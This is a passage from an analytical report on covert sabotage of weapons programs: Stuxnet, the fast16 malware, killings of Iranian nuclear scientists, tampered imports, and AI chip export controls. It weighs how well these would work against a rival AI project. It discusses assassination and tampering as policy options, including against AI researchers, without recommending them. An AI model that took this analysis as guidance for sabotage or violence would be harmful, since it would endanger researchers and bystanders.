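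Barzashka's figures show that Stuxnet did not stop the program, but they are weaker evidence that it helped Iran. Iran was already adding centrifuges quickly before the attack and might have added more without it. The decision to enrich to a higher level was also partly political. Stuxnet helped Iran overall only if the security improvements it prompted blocked a later, more damaging attack, and nobody outside the governments involved can check that. Her point about weaknesses still matters to anyone who plans to use sabotage repeatedly.

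### Making engineers distrust their work

The sabotage may have hurt Iran more through confusion and mistrust than through broken machines. Before the malware was discovered, the engineers at Natanz had no good explanation for the failures, and their displays showed normal operation. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, repeats Sanger's account that the plant's managers blamed human error. Sanger also reported that Iran fired people and came to distrust the plant's instruments so much that it posted staff in the centrifuge halls to radio back what they saw.

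Langner thinks this was part of the plan. He compares Iran with Pakistan, which went from nothing to producing enriched uranium in about two years, with less money and older control technology. Iran took more than ten years. Stuxnet arrived too late in that period to explain most of the difference, but the difference does suggest that Iran's engineers were already struggling, which would have made them more likely to expect failures and to blame themselves for new ones.

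After 2010 the engineers knew that sabotage was possible, and as Zero Day notes, any glitch might make them suspect it. Checking for sabotage takes time even when there has been none, so a discovered attack can keep slowing a program after the malware is gone. But a program that learns to check its equipment efficiently will lose less time to each false alarm and be better protected against real attacks.

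Another piece of malware, called fast16, seems to have been designed almost entirely to create distrust. Its oldest parts date from 2005, but it was not publicly known until April 2026, when the cybersecurity company SentinelOne described it in a report titled *fast16*. SentinelOne found that it secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations, but could not say for certain which programs it attacked or why. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the malware targeted two commercial programs that simulate crashes and explosions, and that it interfered only during simulations of a nuclear weapon's detonation.

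According to Zero Day, the fast16 malware made the pressure inside the simulated bomb appear too low, so a design that might have worked seemed to fail. The engineers could then waste months fixing a problem that did not exist. Rerunning the calculation on another computer on the same network would not have helped, because fast16 spread to those machines too. David Albright, the Institute's president, said that errors as small as 1 to 5 percent could mislead the engineers.

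Symantec is more cautious about the effect. An expert might have noticed that the altered results were inconsistent. Symantec also found signs that the attackers had added support for an older version of one program after a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the newer version for the strange results and gone back to the older one, leading the attackers to target that version too. If so, the sabotage wasted at least some of the engineers' time, but the evidence is indirect.

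Albright thinks Iran was the likely target, though he can't rule out North Korea or Syria. In a leaked list of files, the US National Security Agency told American hackers to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests the United States or an ally made it. Nobody has shown how much delay fast16 caused. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, but Albright believes the work continued on a much smaller scale, mainly through computer simulations. If he is right, fast16 attacked one of the few parts of the program that were still active.

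The malware also shows how incomplete the public record is. For about 20 years, anyone counting successful cyberattacks on nuclear programs would have left it out. Other attacks may have worked better than Stuxnet and remained secret because they worked, and some failures may never have been reported.

### Whether Stuxnet averted an Israeli strike

The best argument for Stuxnet may be that it gave Israel a reason not to bomb Natanz. In Aanonsen's account, Israel was pressing for a strike, and Bush could either support one or continue negotiations that might not reassure Israel. The United States was already fighting in Iraq, so another war looked politically impossible. Bush reportedly told his staff he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyberattack.

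Officials told Sanger that the United States brought Israel into the operation partly to persuade it not to strike. This makes sense, because sabotage can't reassure an ally that doesn't know about it. Israeli officials who helped build Stuxnet could see for themselves that it might work. The political scientists Jason Healey and Robert Jervis have since described some cyberattacks in terms much like Schram's idea of a steam valve.

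But Israel may have held back for other reasons. In 2008 Bush refused to give it the bunker-busting bombs it wanted for a strike or to let its aircraft fly over Iraq. Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister from 2007 to 2013, said in recordings broadcast on Israeli television in 2015 that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012. By his account, the plans failed because of doubts about the military's readiness, opposition from other ministers and a scheduling conflict with an American exercise. He had a political interest in telling the story this way. If his account is even roughly true, the leaders who most wanted a strike still wanted one in 2010, when Stuxnet was doing its most visible damage.

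Lindsay's conclusion that cyberattacks are most attractive "when deterrence is intact" suggests another reason to doubt that sabotage prevents war. A government may choose sabotage because it has already decided that open war is too dangerous, and that decision would explain both the sabotage and the absence of war. This seems to fit the United States in 2006 well, but it fits Israel less well, since Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

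Stuxnet probably helped American officials argue for patience between about 2007 and 2009, when Israel could still hope that it would work. The evidence that it prevented a strike is much weaker. Even the highest estimate of the delay, two years, would have ended well before the 2015 nuclear deal, so sanctions, American pressure and divisions within Israel's government must have done much to prevent one. In Schram's model, a few months' delay might not have been enough to make waiting better than fighting.

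Any postponement ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and other sites. A headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation news 5/5/26* (2026) reads "Two Wars Later, Iran's Nuclear Question Is Still on the Table". Stuxnet's delay looks small compared with the goal of ending Iran's program, but air strikes have not achieved that goal either, and they killed far more people.

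### The attempt against North Korea

The United States reportedly tried the same approach against North Korea and failed. Reuters reported in 2015, citing people familiar with the operation, that American agencies had developed related malware at about the same time as Stuxnet. This malware would activate on computers with Korean-language settings, but the agencies could not get it onto the machines that ran the nuclear weapons program. North Korea allowed very few people to use the internet or travel abroad, and its nuclear program was even more isolated.

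This account rests on unnamed sources, and neither government has confirmed it, but it fits what is known about how Stuxnet worked. Getting into Natanz took a person on the inside or a worker with an infected USB stick, and the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. North Korea's program probably used similar centrifuge technology, so if the report is right, the obstacle was access rather than a lack of ways to cause damage.

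One success and one reported failure can't show how often cyber sabotage works. Stuxnet showed that malware can physically damage an isolated plant and stay hidden for years. Similar malware might fail in a country with fewer foreign contacts, and a developer might restore a damaged AI model faster than Iran replaced its centrifuges. An AI holdout might be easier to reach than North Korea's weapons program, because it would probably need foreign chips and would want to follow research abroad. But the holdout could still keep its most important computers off the internet and let only a few trusted people near them.

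Iran also let inspectors count its centrifuges every few months. Their reports helped outsiders judge the damage, and presumably helped the attackers too. A state that barred inspectors would be harder to sabotage, and the saboteur would have to guess whether the attack had worked.

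## What killing scientists did to weapons programs

While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, someone began killing people who worked on Iran's nuclear program. States had targeted weapons scientists before. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who are writing a book on the practice, have gathered nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025. They describe the cases in *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, a June 2025 article on Georgia Tech's website.

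### Nearly 100 cases

Jordan and Whitlark count any case in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. The cases range from the capture of German physicists in the 1940s to the 1980 bombing of an Italian engineer's home, allegedly by Israel's intelligence service Mossad, as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq. At least four countries have attacked scientists from nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly did so most often, but Britain and the Soviet Union did too. Since 1950 the targets have mostly worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran.

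Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end one, and that it could make a government want nuclear weapons more. They point out that Iran may have thousands of other scientists. By the time of an earlier talk, Whitlark had counted 48 killings. She remarked that 48 isn't many if the killings work but is a lot if they don't, according to the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*.

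Comparing programs that lost scientists with programs that didn't would not show whether the killings worked, because states target the programs they fear most. Suppose a feared program has a 60 percent chance of producing a bomb if left alone and a 40 percent chance if its enemies kill some of its scientists, while a less feared program that nobody attacks has a 20 percent chance. The attacked programs would succeed twice as often as the less feared ones, so the killings would look useless even though they had prevented a third of the bombs that the attacked programs would otherwise have produced.

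It is also easy to give the killings too much credit. In 1980 someone beat the head of Iraq's nuclear program to death in a Paris hotel room, and Iraq never got a bomb. But Israel bombed Iraq's reactor a year later, and war and inspections ended the program after 1991. William Tobey of Harvard's Belfer Center argues in *Overview* (2020), an update of a 2012 article, that states resort to assassination when diplomacy seems to have failed and time is short. States in that position are likely to be trying other measures as well.

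### From denial to public claims in Iran

| Date | Attack | Who claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hassanpour, a physicist, dies of reported gas poisoning, possibly an accident | Nobody |
| January 2010 | A bomb on a motorbike kills Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor | Nobody |
| November 2010 | Bombs kill Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, and wound Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Nobody |
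| July 2011 | Two gunmen kill Darioush Rezaeinejad | Nobody |
| January 2012 | A bomb kills Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at Natanz | Nobody |
| November 2020 | A remote-controlled machine gun kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Nobody at the time |
| June 2025 | Israeli strikes kill more than a dozen scientists during a 12-day war | Israel |
| February to April 2026 | Strikes in a second war kill senior and junior scientists | Israel, for the senior ones |

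Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the early killings, and all three denied involvement. The number of victims is uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten between 2007 and the 2025 war, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six before that war. Deaths of uncertain cause, such as Hassanpour's, may explain the difference.

Fakhrizadeh had led the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program until 2003, and later founded SPND, a military research organization that Western governments accuse of preserving the weapons know-how. In *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, Perkovich (2020) doubted that Fakhrizadeh's killers mainly wanted to delay an Iranian bomb. That motive would make sense only if Iran had decided to build one and losing one official would matter a great deal. Perkovich thought the aim was to stop Iran from reaching an understanding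 with the incoming Biden administration. If so, the length of any delay is a poor measure of whether the killing worked. Iran still had its nuclear program, and it raised its enrichment level soon after the killing.

In June 2025 Israel began killing Iranian nuclear scientists openly. An Israeli officer who helped plan the killings told the American television documentary *Strike on Iran* (Frontline, 2026) that planners had studied about 100 scientists and picked the most valuable. Nine died in the opening wave, and the Israeli military announced their deaths the next day in *The IDF Eliminated Nine Senior Scientists and Experts in the Iranian Nuclear Project* (2025). The Institute later identified 19 dead, including 11 on an Israeli list of senior nuclear scientists. Israel may not have intended to kill all the others. One was an AI expert who may have died because a bomb hit the building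 next door, and another was the wife of a man on the list.

Israel had little need for deniability while it was openly fighting an air war, and claiming the killings could frighten the surviving scientists. The 2025 campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether secret killings can substitute for war, since the war had already begun.

Iran had reportedly moved more than 15 of its leading scientists into hiding by August 2025 (National Security Journal, *Iran's Hiding Nuclear Scientists Might Be 'Dead Men Walking'*, 2025). When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the first strikes killed SPND's chairman. Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war* (CNN, April 2026) describes the later death of Mohammad Reza Kia, who was a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017 and left little public trace beyond a few papers. An Israeli security source told CNN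 that the targets included "the ranks that could replace them".

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of the knowledge in a weapons program is tacit: skill that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. For example, a drawing can show the shape of an explosive charge but not why the last three castings cracked. Managers also learn which teams to trust and how the parts of a secret project fit together.

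The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (2012), argues that killing key scientists might disrupt a weapons program more than sanctions or even bombing its factories. He thinks that if Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had died in 1943 or 1944, the United States probably would not have had an atomic bomb by August 1945. Their deaths would have mattered less in 1941, when others could have taken their place, or in July 1945, when the work was mostly done. He also thinks the structure of an organization affects how much such deaths disrupt it more than its size does.

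A hypothetical project that needs ten skills illustrates his point about structure. If only one person has each skill, any death stops part of the work until someone else learns that skill. If three people have each skill, for a total of 30, an attacker who kills ten at random has only about a 28 percent chance of wiping out any skill. An attacker who knows who has which skill can wipe out three skills by killing nine people.

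Tobey doubts that attackers usually know this much. They would have to predict which skills a secret program will need next, and at some stages a technician may be more important than a famous physicist. His main example is Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if the German bomb seemed close. He heard nothing alarming and left Heisenberg alone. The German program was making no progress by then, so shooting Heisenberg would not have delayed it. Several Manhattan Project scientists overestimated his role even though they knew him personally.

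### Who takes over

Iran had been preparing successors for years. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that the eleven men on Israel's list had an average age of 60 and that ten of them held university posts. They had supervised many students, so some of what they knew had already spread. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran's substitutes are "maybe the next league down" but will get the job done eventually (Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025).

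The program's leaders had also tried to protect it against this kind of loss. When Iran scaled down the Amad Plan in 2003, the leaders discussed how to preserve its abilities. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in 2025, wanted staff to document everything they had done, and Alimohammadi urged his colleagues not to lose good people. Israel later targeted the documents too, stealing much of the program's archive in 2018 and destroying another copy in 2025.

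Students who read the old reports still won't have tested the components themselves. Nine of the eleven scientists killed had worked on the Amad Plan, and six had been senior managers at SPND. The Institute argues that in such a secretive program, only a few people probably understood how all the parts of a weapon were meant to work together. It concludes that Iran could manage the earlier, isolated losses but may take far longer to recover from those of June 2025.

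### Fear and resolve

Killings can also discourage people from joining a program. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists and offered rewards to informants. A physicist invited to join a secret project now has to wonder whether a colleague will reveal it. This deterrent effect could last longer than the effect of losing any one scientist, but it is hard to measure because people who choose another career don't usually explain why.

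The CIA had earlier combined fear with an offer of escape. Kevin Chalker, a former officer, told The New Yorker that the agency proposed persuading Iranian scientists to defect instead of simply killing them. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes his paraphrase of the pitch to the White House: "if they say no, then you can kill them". A more senior official confirmed the outline of his account. ProPublica's *Spy Schools* describes how the CIA secretly paid for scientific conferences abroad so that its officers could approach Iranians there. Defection removes a scientist's expertise from the program, as killing him would, and the defector can also describe the program to the other side.

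Violence can also harden people. After surviving a 2010 bombing, Abbasi-Davani ran Iran's atomic energy agency from 2011 to 2013. He later said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. In 2025 thousands of people attended the funerals of the scientists killed in the first strikes, and Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, honors the dead as martyrs. Public mourning makes it harder for a government to defend giving up the program, though it doesn't show that more Iranians wanted a nuclear weapon.

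Tobey also argues that killing scientists can make it harder to replace sabotage with inspections, because inspectors need to identify and interview the people who work on a program. In 2011 Abbasi-Davani complained that international sanctions documents had listed the names and addresses of scientists whom assassins later killed, and he demanded that the International Atomic Energy Agency "clear its name". Tobey found no evidence for the accusation, but a government can use it as an excuse to hide its experts. A program that fears assassins will also guard its secrets more closely.

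### How long the killings delayed Iran

Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said the June 2025 killings set Iran back "by quite a number of years". The head of Iran's atomic energy agency told Frontline that the killings had "zero impact" because the dead were university lecturers. Both men had obvious motives for their claims. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five scientists, was more candid, saying their deaths left a gap that would take time to fill.

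American intelligence estimates suggest a shorter delay than Zarka's. Sources told Reuters that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built a bomb in three to six months, and that afterward the estimate rose to nine months to a year (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, Miami Herald). That delay of three to nine months includes the effect of bombing Iran's enrichment plants as well as the killings. Two months into the 2026 war, after more scientists had died, the estimate had not changed.

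David Albright, the Institute's president, told Reuters that the killings had made an Iranian bomb much less certain to work. This is compatible with the intelligence estimates, which concern how soon Iran could build one. The Institute's May 2026 assessment is bleaker for Iran. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute found a major setback from the combined loss of people, buildings and equipment.

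Iran might also get around the loss by choosing a simpler weapon. Six of the eleven men were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, as an implosion bomb requires. A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needs more uranium but much less of this skill. Nicole Grajewski, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that Iran could build a gun-type bomb within one to two years if the war stopped.

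Tobey is probably right about uranium enrichment, which employs many people and uses methods Iran has practiced for decades. The Institute and Wellerstein have a stronger case about warhead design, where a small group did the work in secret and few people had hands-on experience. Tobey was also writing about the loss of a few individuals, whereas in 2025 Israel killed much of a generation of senior scientists in less than two weeks. But if producing the uranium takes longer than building the warhead, even a serious loss of warhead designers may not delay the first bomb.

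### The legal dispute

In wartime, armies may not deliberately attack civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapons scientist ever does. *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by law professor Michael Schmitt, sets out three Red Cross tests for direct participation. The civilian's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other.

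The dispute is mostly about direct cause. The Red Cross requires the harm to follow from the act in a single step, which normally excludes designing weapons. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* takes this view and calls the deliberate killing of Iran's scientists a war crime. The United States regards civilians who hold key positions in a weapons program as possible targets. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that SPND's weapons experts were taking a direct part in hostilities because their rare skills could decide the conflict.

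Schmitt's test is how critical a person's work is to the use of force, and it excludes general research that a weapons program merely finds useful. He leans toward thinking the strikes were lawful but says he lacks the facts to be sure. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer D'Alessandra says their legality depends on whether Iran was actively pursuing a weapon and whether the scientists' work was essential to it. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not actively pursuing one, which counts against the strikes under her test.

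All these arguments depend on there being a war. Iran and Israel were not openly at war in 2010 or 2020, and human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. A state that assassinates scientists to avoid a war therefore has a weaker legal defense than one that kills them during a war.

### Moral objections and replies

In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani call threats against scientists morally indefensible, whoever makes them. They argue that the world needs these experts to cooperate across borders on nuclear dangers, and note that Iran's government has itself intimidated and imprisoned its scientists. Tobey warns that the world would become less just and more dangerous if every country felt free to kill foreigners for improving their own countries' defenses. Wellerstein asks what would happen if bombs started going off around the American weapons laboratories.

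Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replies that the Iranians were legitimate targets because they were helping to arm a government that has called for Israel's elimination. He adds that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. That may be true, but what Nazi Germany would have done is a poor guide to what is right. His first argument is stronger, though it applies only to people who were actually building a weapon.

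The attacks also killed scientists' neighbors and relatives. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, told Frontline that the strike killed his daughter, grandson and son-in-law. The Israeli planner said his forces had done everything possible to limit such deaths. Another scientist, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, survived an attack that killed his 17-year-old son, then died in a second strike. A local official quoted by Airwars said the second strike killed nine people and injured 33.

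Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst in Geneva, asked in June 2025 where a campaign of killing scientists would stop, and whether Israel would start killing physics students. A program can recover as long as it has people left to train, so an attacker has reason to target younger people. Less than a year later, an Israeli source openly described possible successors as targets.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

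Delaney's escalation ladder for a conflict over superintelligence includes repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers. He lists this as something a desperate state might do but does not recommend it. The Iranian record gives some reason to doubt that such killings would achieve much against a leading AI power.

AI developers depend on tacit knowledge. Engineers learn from experience how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. David Luan believed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a frontier model's computing budget. If he was right, an AI project might look as vulnerable as the Manhattan Project does in Wellerstein's account.

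But the top companies employ thousands of technical staff, and people who change jobs take their know-how with them. Several companies can build similar models, so a skill one company loses may survive at another. Researchers have also published many of the basic methods. AI engineers can get real practice by building commercial products, whereas warhead designers can get it only in a weapons program. The leading AI countries therefore resemble the large programs Tobey had in mind. A holdout working in secret under a worldwide ban would be more vulnerable, because it might rely on a few experts and could not recruit openly.

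AI systems also do a growing share of the research. They leave records of their work in code and experiment logs, and a developer can run as many copies of a system as its chips allow. As that share grows, killing researchers would probably cause less delay, and a saboteur would have to destroy computers instead. For a time, though, the few people who direct the AI systems might matter more than any single researcher does now. Killing them could leave a project running with less competent supervision, which should worry anyone who fears losing control of superintelligence. Fear of being killed could have a similar effect if the most cautious researchers quit first.

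The legal case for killing AI researchers would also be weaker. Most work for private companies on products with many peaceful uses, and their countries are not at war. Even Schmitt's broad test would not cover someone whose general research might one day help an army.

Governments can peacefully take expertise away from a rival's AI project by offering its researchers visas and well-paid jobs. This works slowly, and only on people who are free to leave, but the government doesn't need to deny its involvement.

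## What tampering with and intercepting supplies achieved

Few weapons programs make everything they need. Pumps, special metals and other supplies bought abroad pass through factories, ports and middlemen, where a rival can reach them more easily than inside a guarded plant. Interdiction means interfering with these supplies, whether by openly refusing an export license, secretly selling parts that will fail, or something in between.

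| Method | What it requires | How the buyer adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a purchase | Laws or pressure that bind the supplier | Buys through front companies or from another country |
| Seizing or destroying a shipment | Knowledge of the cargo and its route | Splits orders and varies routes |
| Selling defective parts | A supplier the buyer trusts | Tests parts on arrival |
| Hiding a fault in good parts | A trusted supplier, and knowledge of how the buyer tests and uses the parts | Changes suppliers or makes its own |

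A government can block thousands of purchases with one law, but tampering takes detailed knowledge of particular orders. The buyer will probably find a crude defect in its first test and lose little. A well-hidden fault may appear only after engineers have installed the part, when it can damage other equipment and make them distrust everything from the same source. If five pumps in a shipment of 100 are faulty and nobody can tell which five, the engineers may have to throw out all 100.

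### Reactor parts for Iraq

In April 1979 a bomb damaged core components for a reactor that France was selling to Iraq. They were awaiting shipment in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast. A previously unknown group of "French ecologists" claimed responsibility. Historians usually attribute the attack to Mossad, but Israel has never admitted it.

France repaired the parts and delivered them, so the bombing delayed the reactor without stopping it. Israel's leaders evidently thought the delay was too short, because they sent aircraft to destroy the reactor in June 1981. Iraq then put far more effort into a secret program to enrich uranium, using an old method whose equipment it could largely build itself. The air raid probably contributed more to this change than the warehouse bombing, but both showed Iraq the danger of relying on one large foreign-built reactor.

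### The BBC China and Libya's decision to disarm

In October 2003 the German owner of the freighter BBC China agreed to Western governments' request to divert it to Taranto, Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts came from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

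How much the seizure had to do with this is disputed. Libyan officials had approached Britain in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and had wanted relief from sanctions since the 1990s. Members of the Bush administration gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. The seizure probably mainly affected the timing. It proved that Libya was still buying equipment while it negotiated, and within weeks Libya let American and British experts visit its weapons sites.

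The loss of the parts themselves mattered less. Officials missed at least one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, after Libya had agreed to disarm. But Libya was in an unusually weak position. It had ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges because it could not make them, and it had few engineers who could take over the work if the network collapsed.

### The Tinners and the doctored equipment

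Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had worked with Khan since the 1970s. He and his sons, Urs and Marco, supplied the network and also worked for the CIA. Urs Tinner said in a Swiss television documentary that he had tipped off American intelligence about centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, according to *Nuclear smuggling suspect says he helped CIA*.

Accounts differ on when the family changed sides. According to SpaceWar, a defense news site, the New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000. Albright and Rietz say in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family turned on the network in 2003. If the earlier date is right, the network went on selling to Libya for about three years while the CIA had a source inside it.

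According to Dawn, the Times also reported that the CIA paid the Tinners $10 million over four years and that the Tinners helped send sabotaged nuclear equipment to Libya and Iran. In 2005, a German magazine had reported that vacuum pumps for enrichment plants reached both countries from the American nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis listed the article in a blog post (Lewis 2006).

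These reports don't show that the Tinners delivered the pumps that American laboratories had doctored. A magazine combined the reports into that story in 2010 and cited David Albright, who had never connected the Tinners' work for the CIA with the laboratories' pumps. His institute then published a correction, *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources*.

Court records are unlikely to settle the matter. The Swiss government decided in 2007 to destroy evidence in the case, the Southeast Missourian reported, and the Tinners refused to discuss their CIA work when their trial opened in 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. By the time they pleaded guilty in a plea bargain, Urs had spent 1,536 days in custody, longer than almost anyone else in the network. His detention is unlikely to encourage other smugglers to help an intelligence agency.

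The Tinners were also unreliable partners. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) concluded that the Tinners gave the CIA centrifuge parts not yet sent to Libya but apparently hid nuclear weapon designs. A state that sabotages a program through a smuggler may not learn what else the smuggler is selling.

### How Iran responded

In 2007 the head of Iran's atomic energy agency said that someone had tampered with imported power supplies, which had failed the year before and destroyed about 50 centrifuges. Iran's first cascade had only 164 machines at the time. He added that his staff now checked imported equipment before using it.

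This checking seems to have helped Iran catch a later attempt. During the nuclear talks under President Obama, Iran discovered that someone had switched a shipment of special aluminum before its engineers installed the tubes, according to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*. Iran then said it was moving ahead quickly with a more advanced centrifuge. The switch may have delayed Iran while it found new metal, but the failure of this later attempt suggests that tampering gets harder to repeat once a buyer knows to look for it.

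Suspicion of sabotage is itself disruptive. According to a 2011 radio report carried by KUNC in Colorado, the Russian builders of Iran's first nuclear power reactor stopped work to check whether Stuxnet had infected it. In the same report, Albright mentions sabotaged motors and vacuum pumps. Parts made in Iran needed less of this checking, which gave the country another reason to rely less on imports.

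Iran never became fully independent of foreign suppliers, and sanctions probably did more than sabotage to push it toward its own production. But by 2010 it could replace a thousand broken centrifuges within months, which Libya could not have done. Interdiction therefore did the most damage early in a program, before the buyer had learned to make the parts.

### The Siberian pipeline story

Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that the CIA let the Soviet Union steal faulty control software, and that this software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No public document confirms this. A former KGB official from the region remembered a much smaller pipeline accident that year and blamed it on bad construction.

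The evidence for the wider operation is better. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed feeding doctored technology to Soviet spies, described it in a 1996 article for a CIA journal. He listed rigged chips in military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline and defective factory plans, but did not mention an explosion.

Even without the explosion, the operation shows how public export controls and secret tampering can work together. Western controls gave the Soviet Union a reason to steal technology. This pushed Soviet buyers toward sources that the CIA could more easily exploit, because a thief can't ask the manufacturer for a repair or complain publicly about the quality.

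### The pagers in Lebanon

In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to the armed group Hezbollah through front companies. Hezbollah had switched to pagers partly because it feared Israel was tracking its members' phones, and this precaution gave Israel the chance to sell it rigged ones.

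The explosions killed about 40 people, at least two of them children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel hit people it could not have found individually, but it had no way of knowing who would be holding the devices or standing nearby when they exploded.

### Why AI chips are a chokepoint

A state that wants to build frontier AI depends on imports even more than Libya did. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, points out that the United States depends on these foreign companies too. American controls therefore work only as long as allied governments cooperate.

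The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions are not complete. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 the government has considered applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

Many chips also reach China illegally. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. In the same article, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. He warns that nobody knows how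 much smuggling goes undetected. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if they miss half of it, and ten times as much if they miss 90 percent.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. As evidence they cite trade figures in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it first shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers.

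Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Some buyers don't need to smuggle chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Chinese developers have also rented computing power from data centers in other countries, so the chips they used never entered China.

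### The rule on rented computing power

The United States moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is American. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

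Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the threshold, which works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across data centers that operate as one. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, that many chips could reach the treaty's limit for a training run in two to four weeks, so the rule is much looser than a ban on frontier training would be. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

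Suppliers reacted before anyone had tested the rule in court. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. A secret operation could not have stopped so many sales at once, because it would have had to reach every supplier separately.

Losing access to overseas data centers could slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all such access. But the government can still grant licenses, and Moonshot might find other sources of computing power.

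Rhodium Group's Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated the effect on China's total computing power in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note. If the United States strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and renting, and stops selling H200s to China, they expect the American lead in computing power to reach twelvefold in 2027 instead of sixfold. Suppose this halved what Chinese developers could use. If better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs by two-thirds each year, those developers could make up the loss in

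ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years

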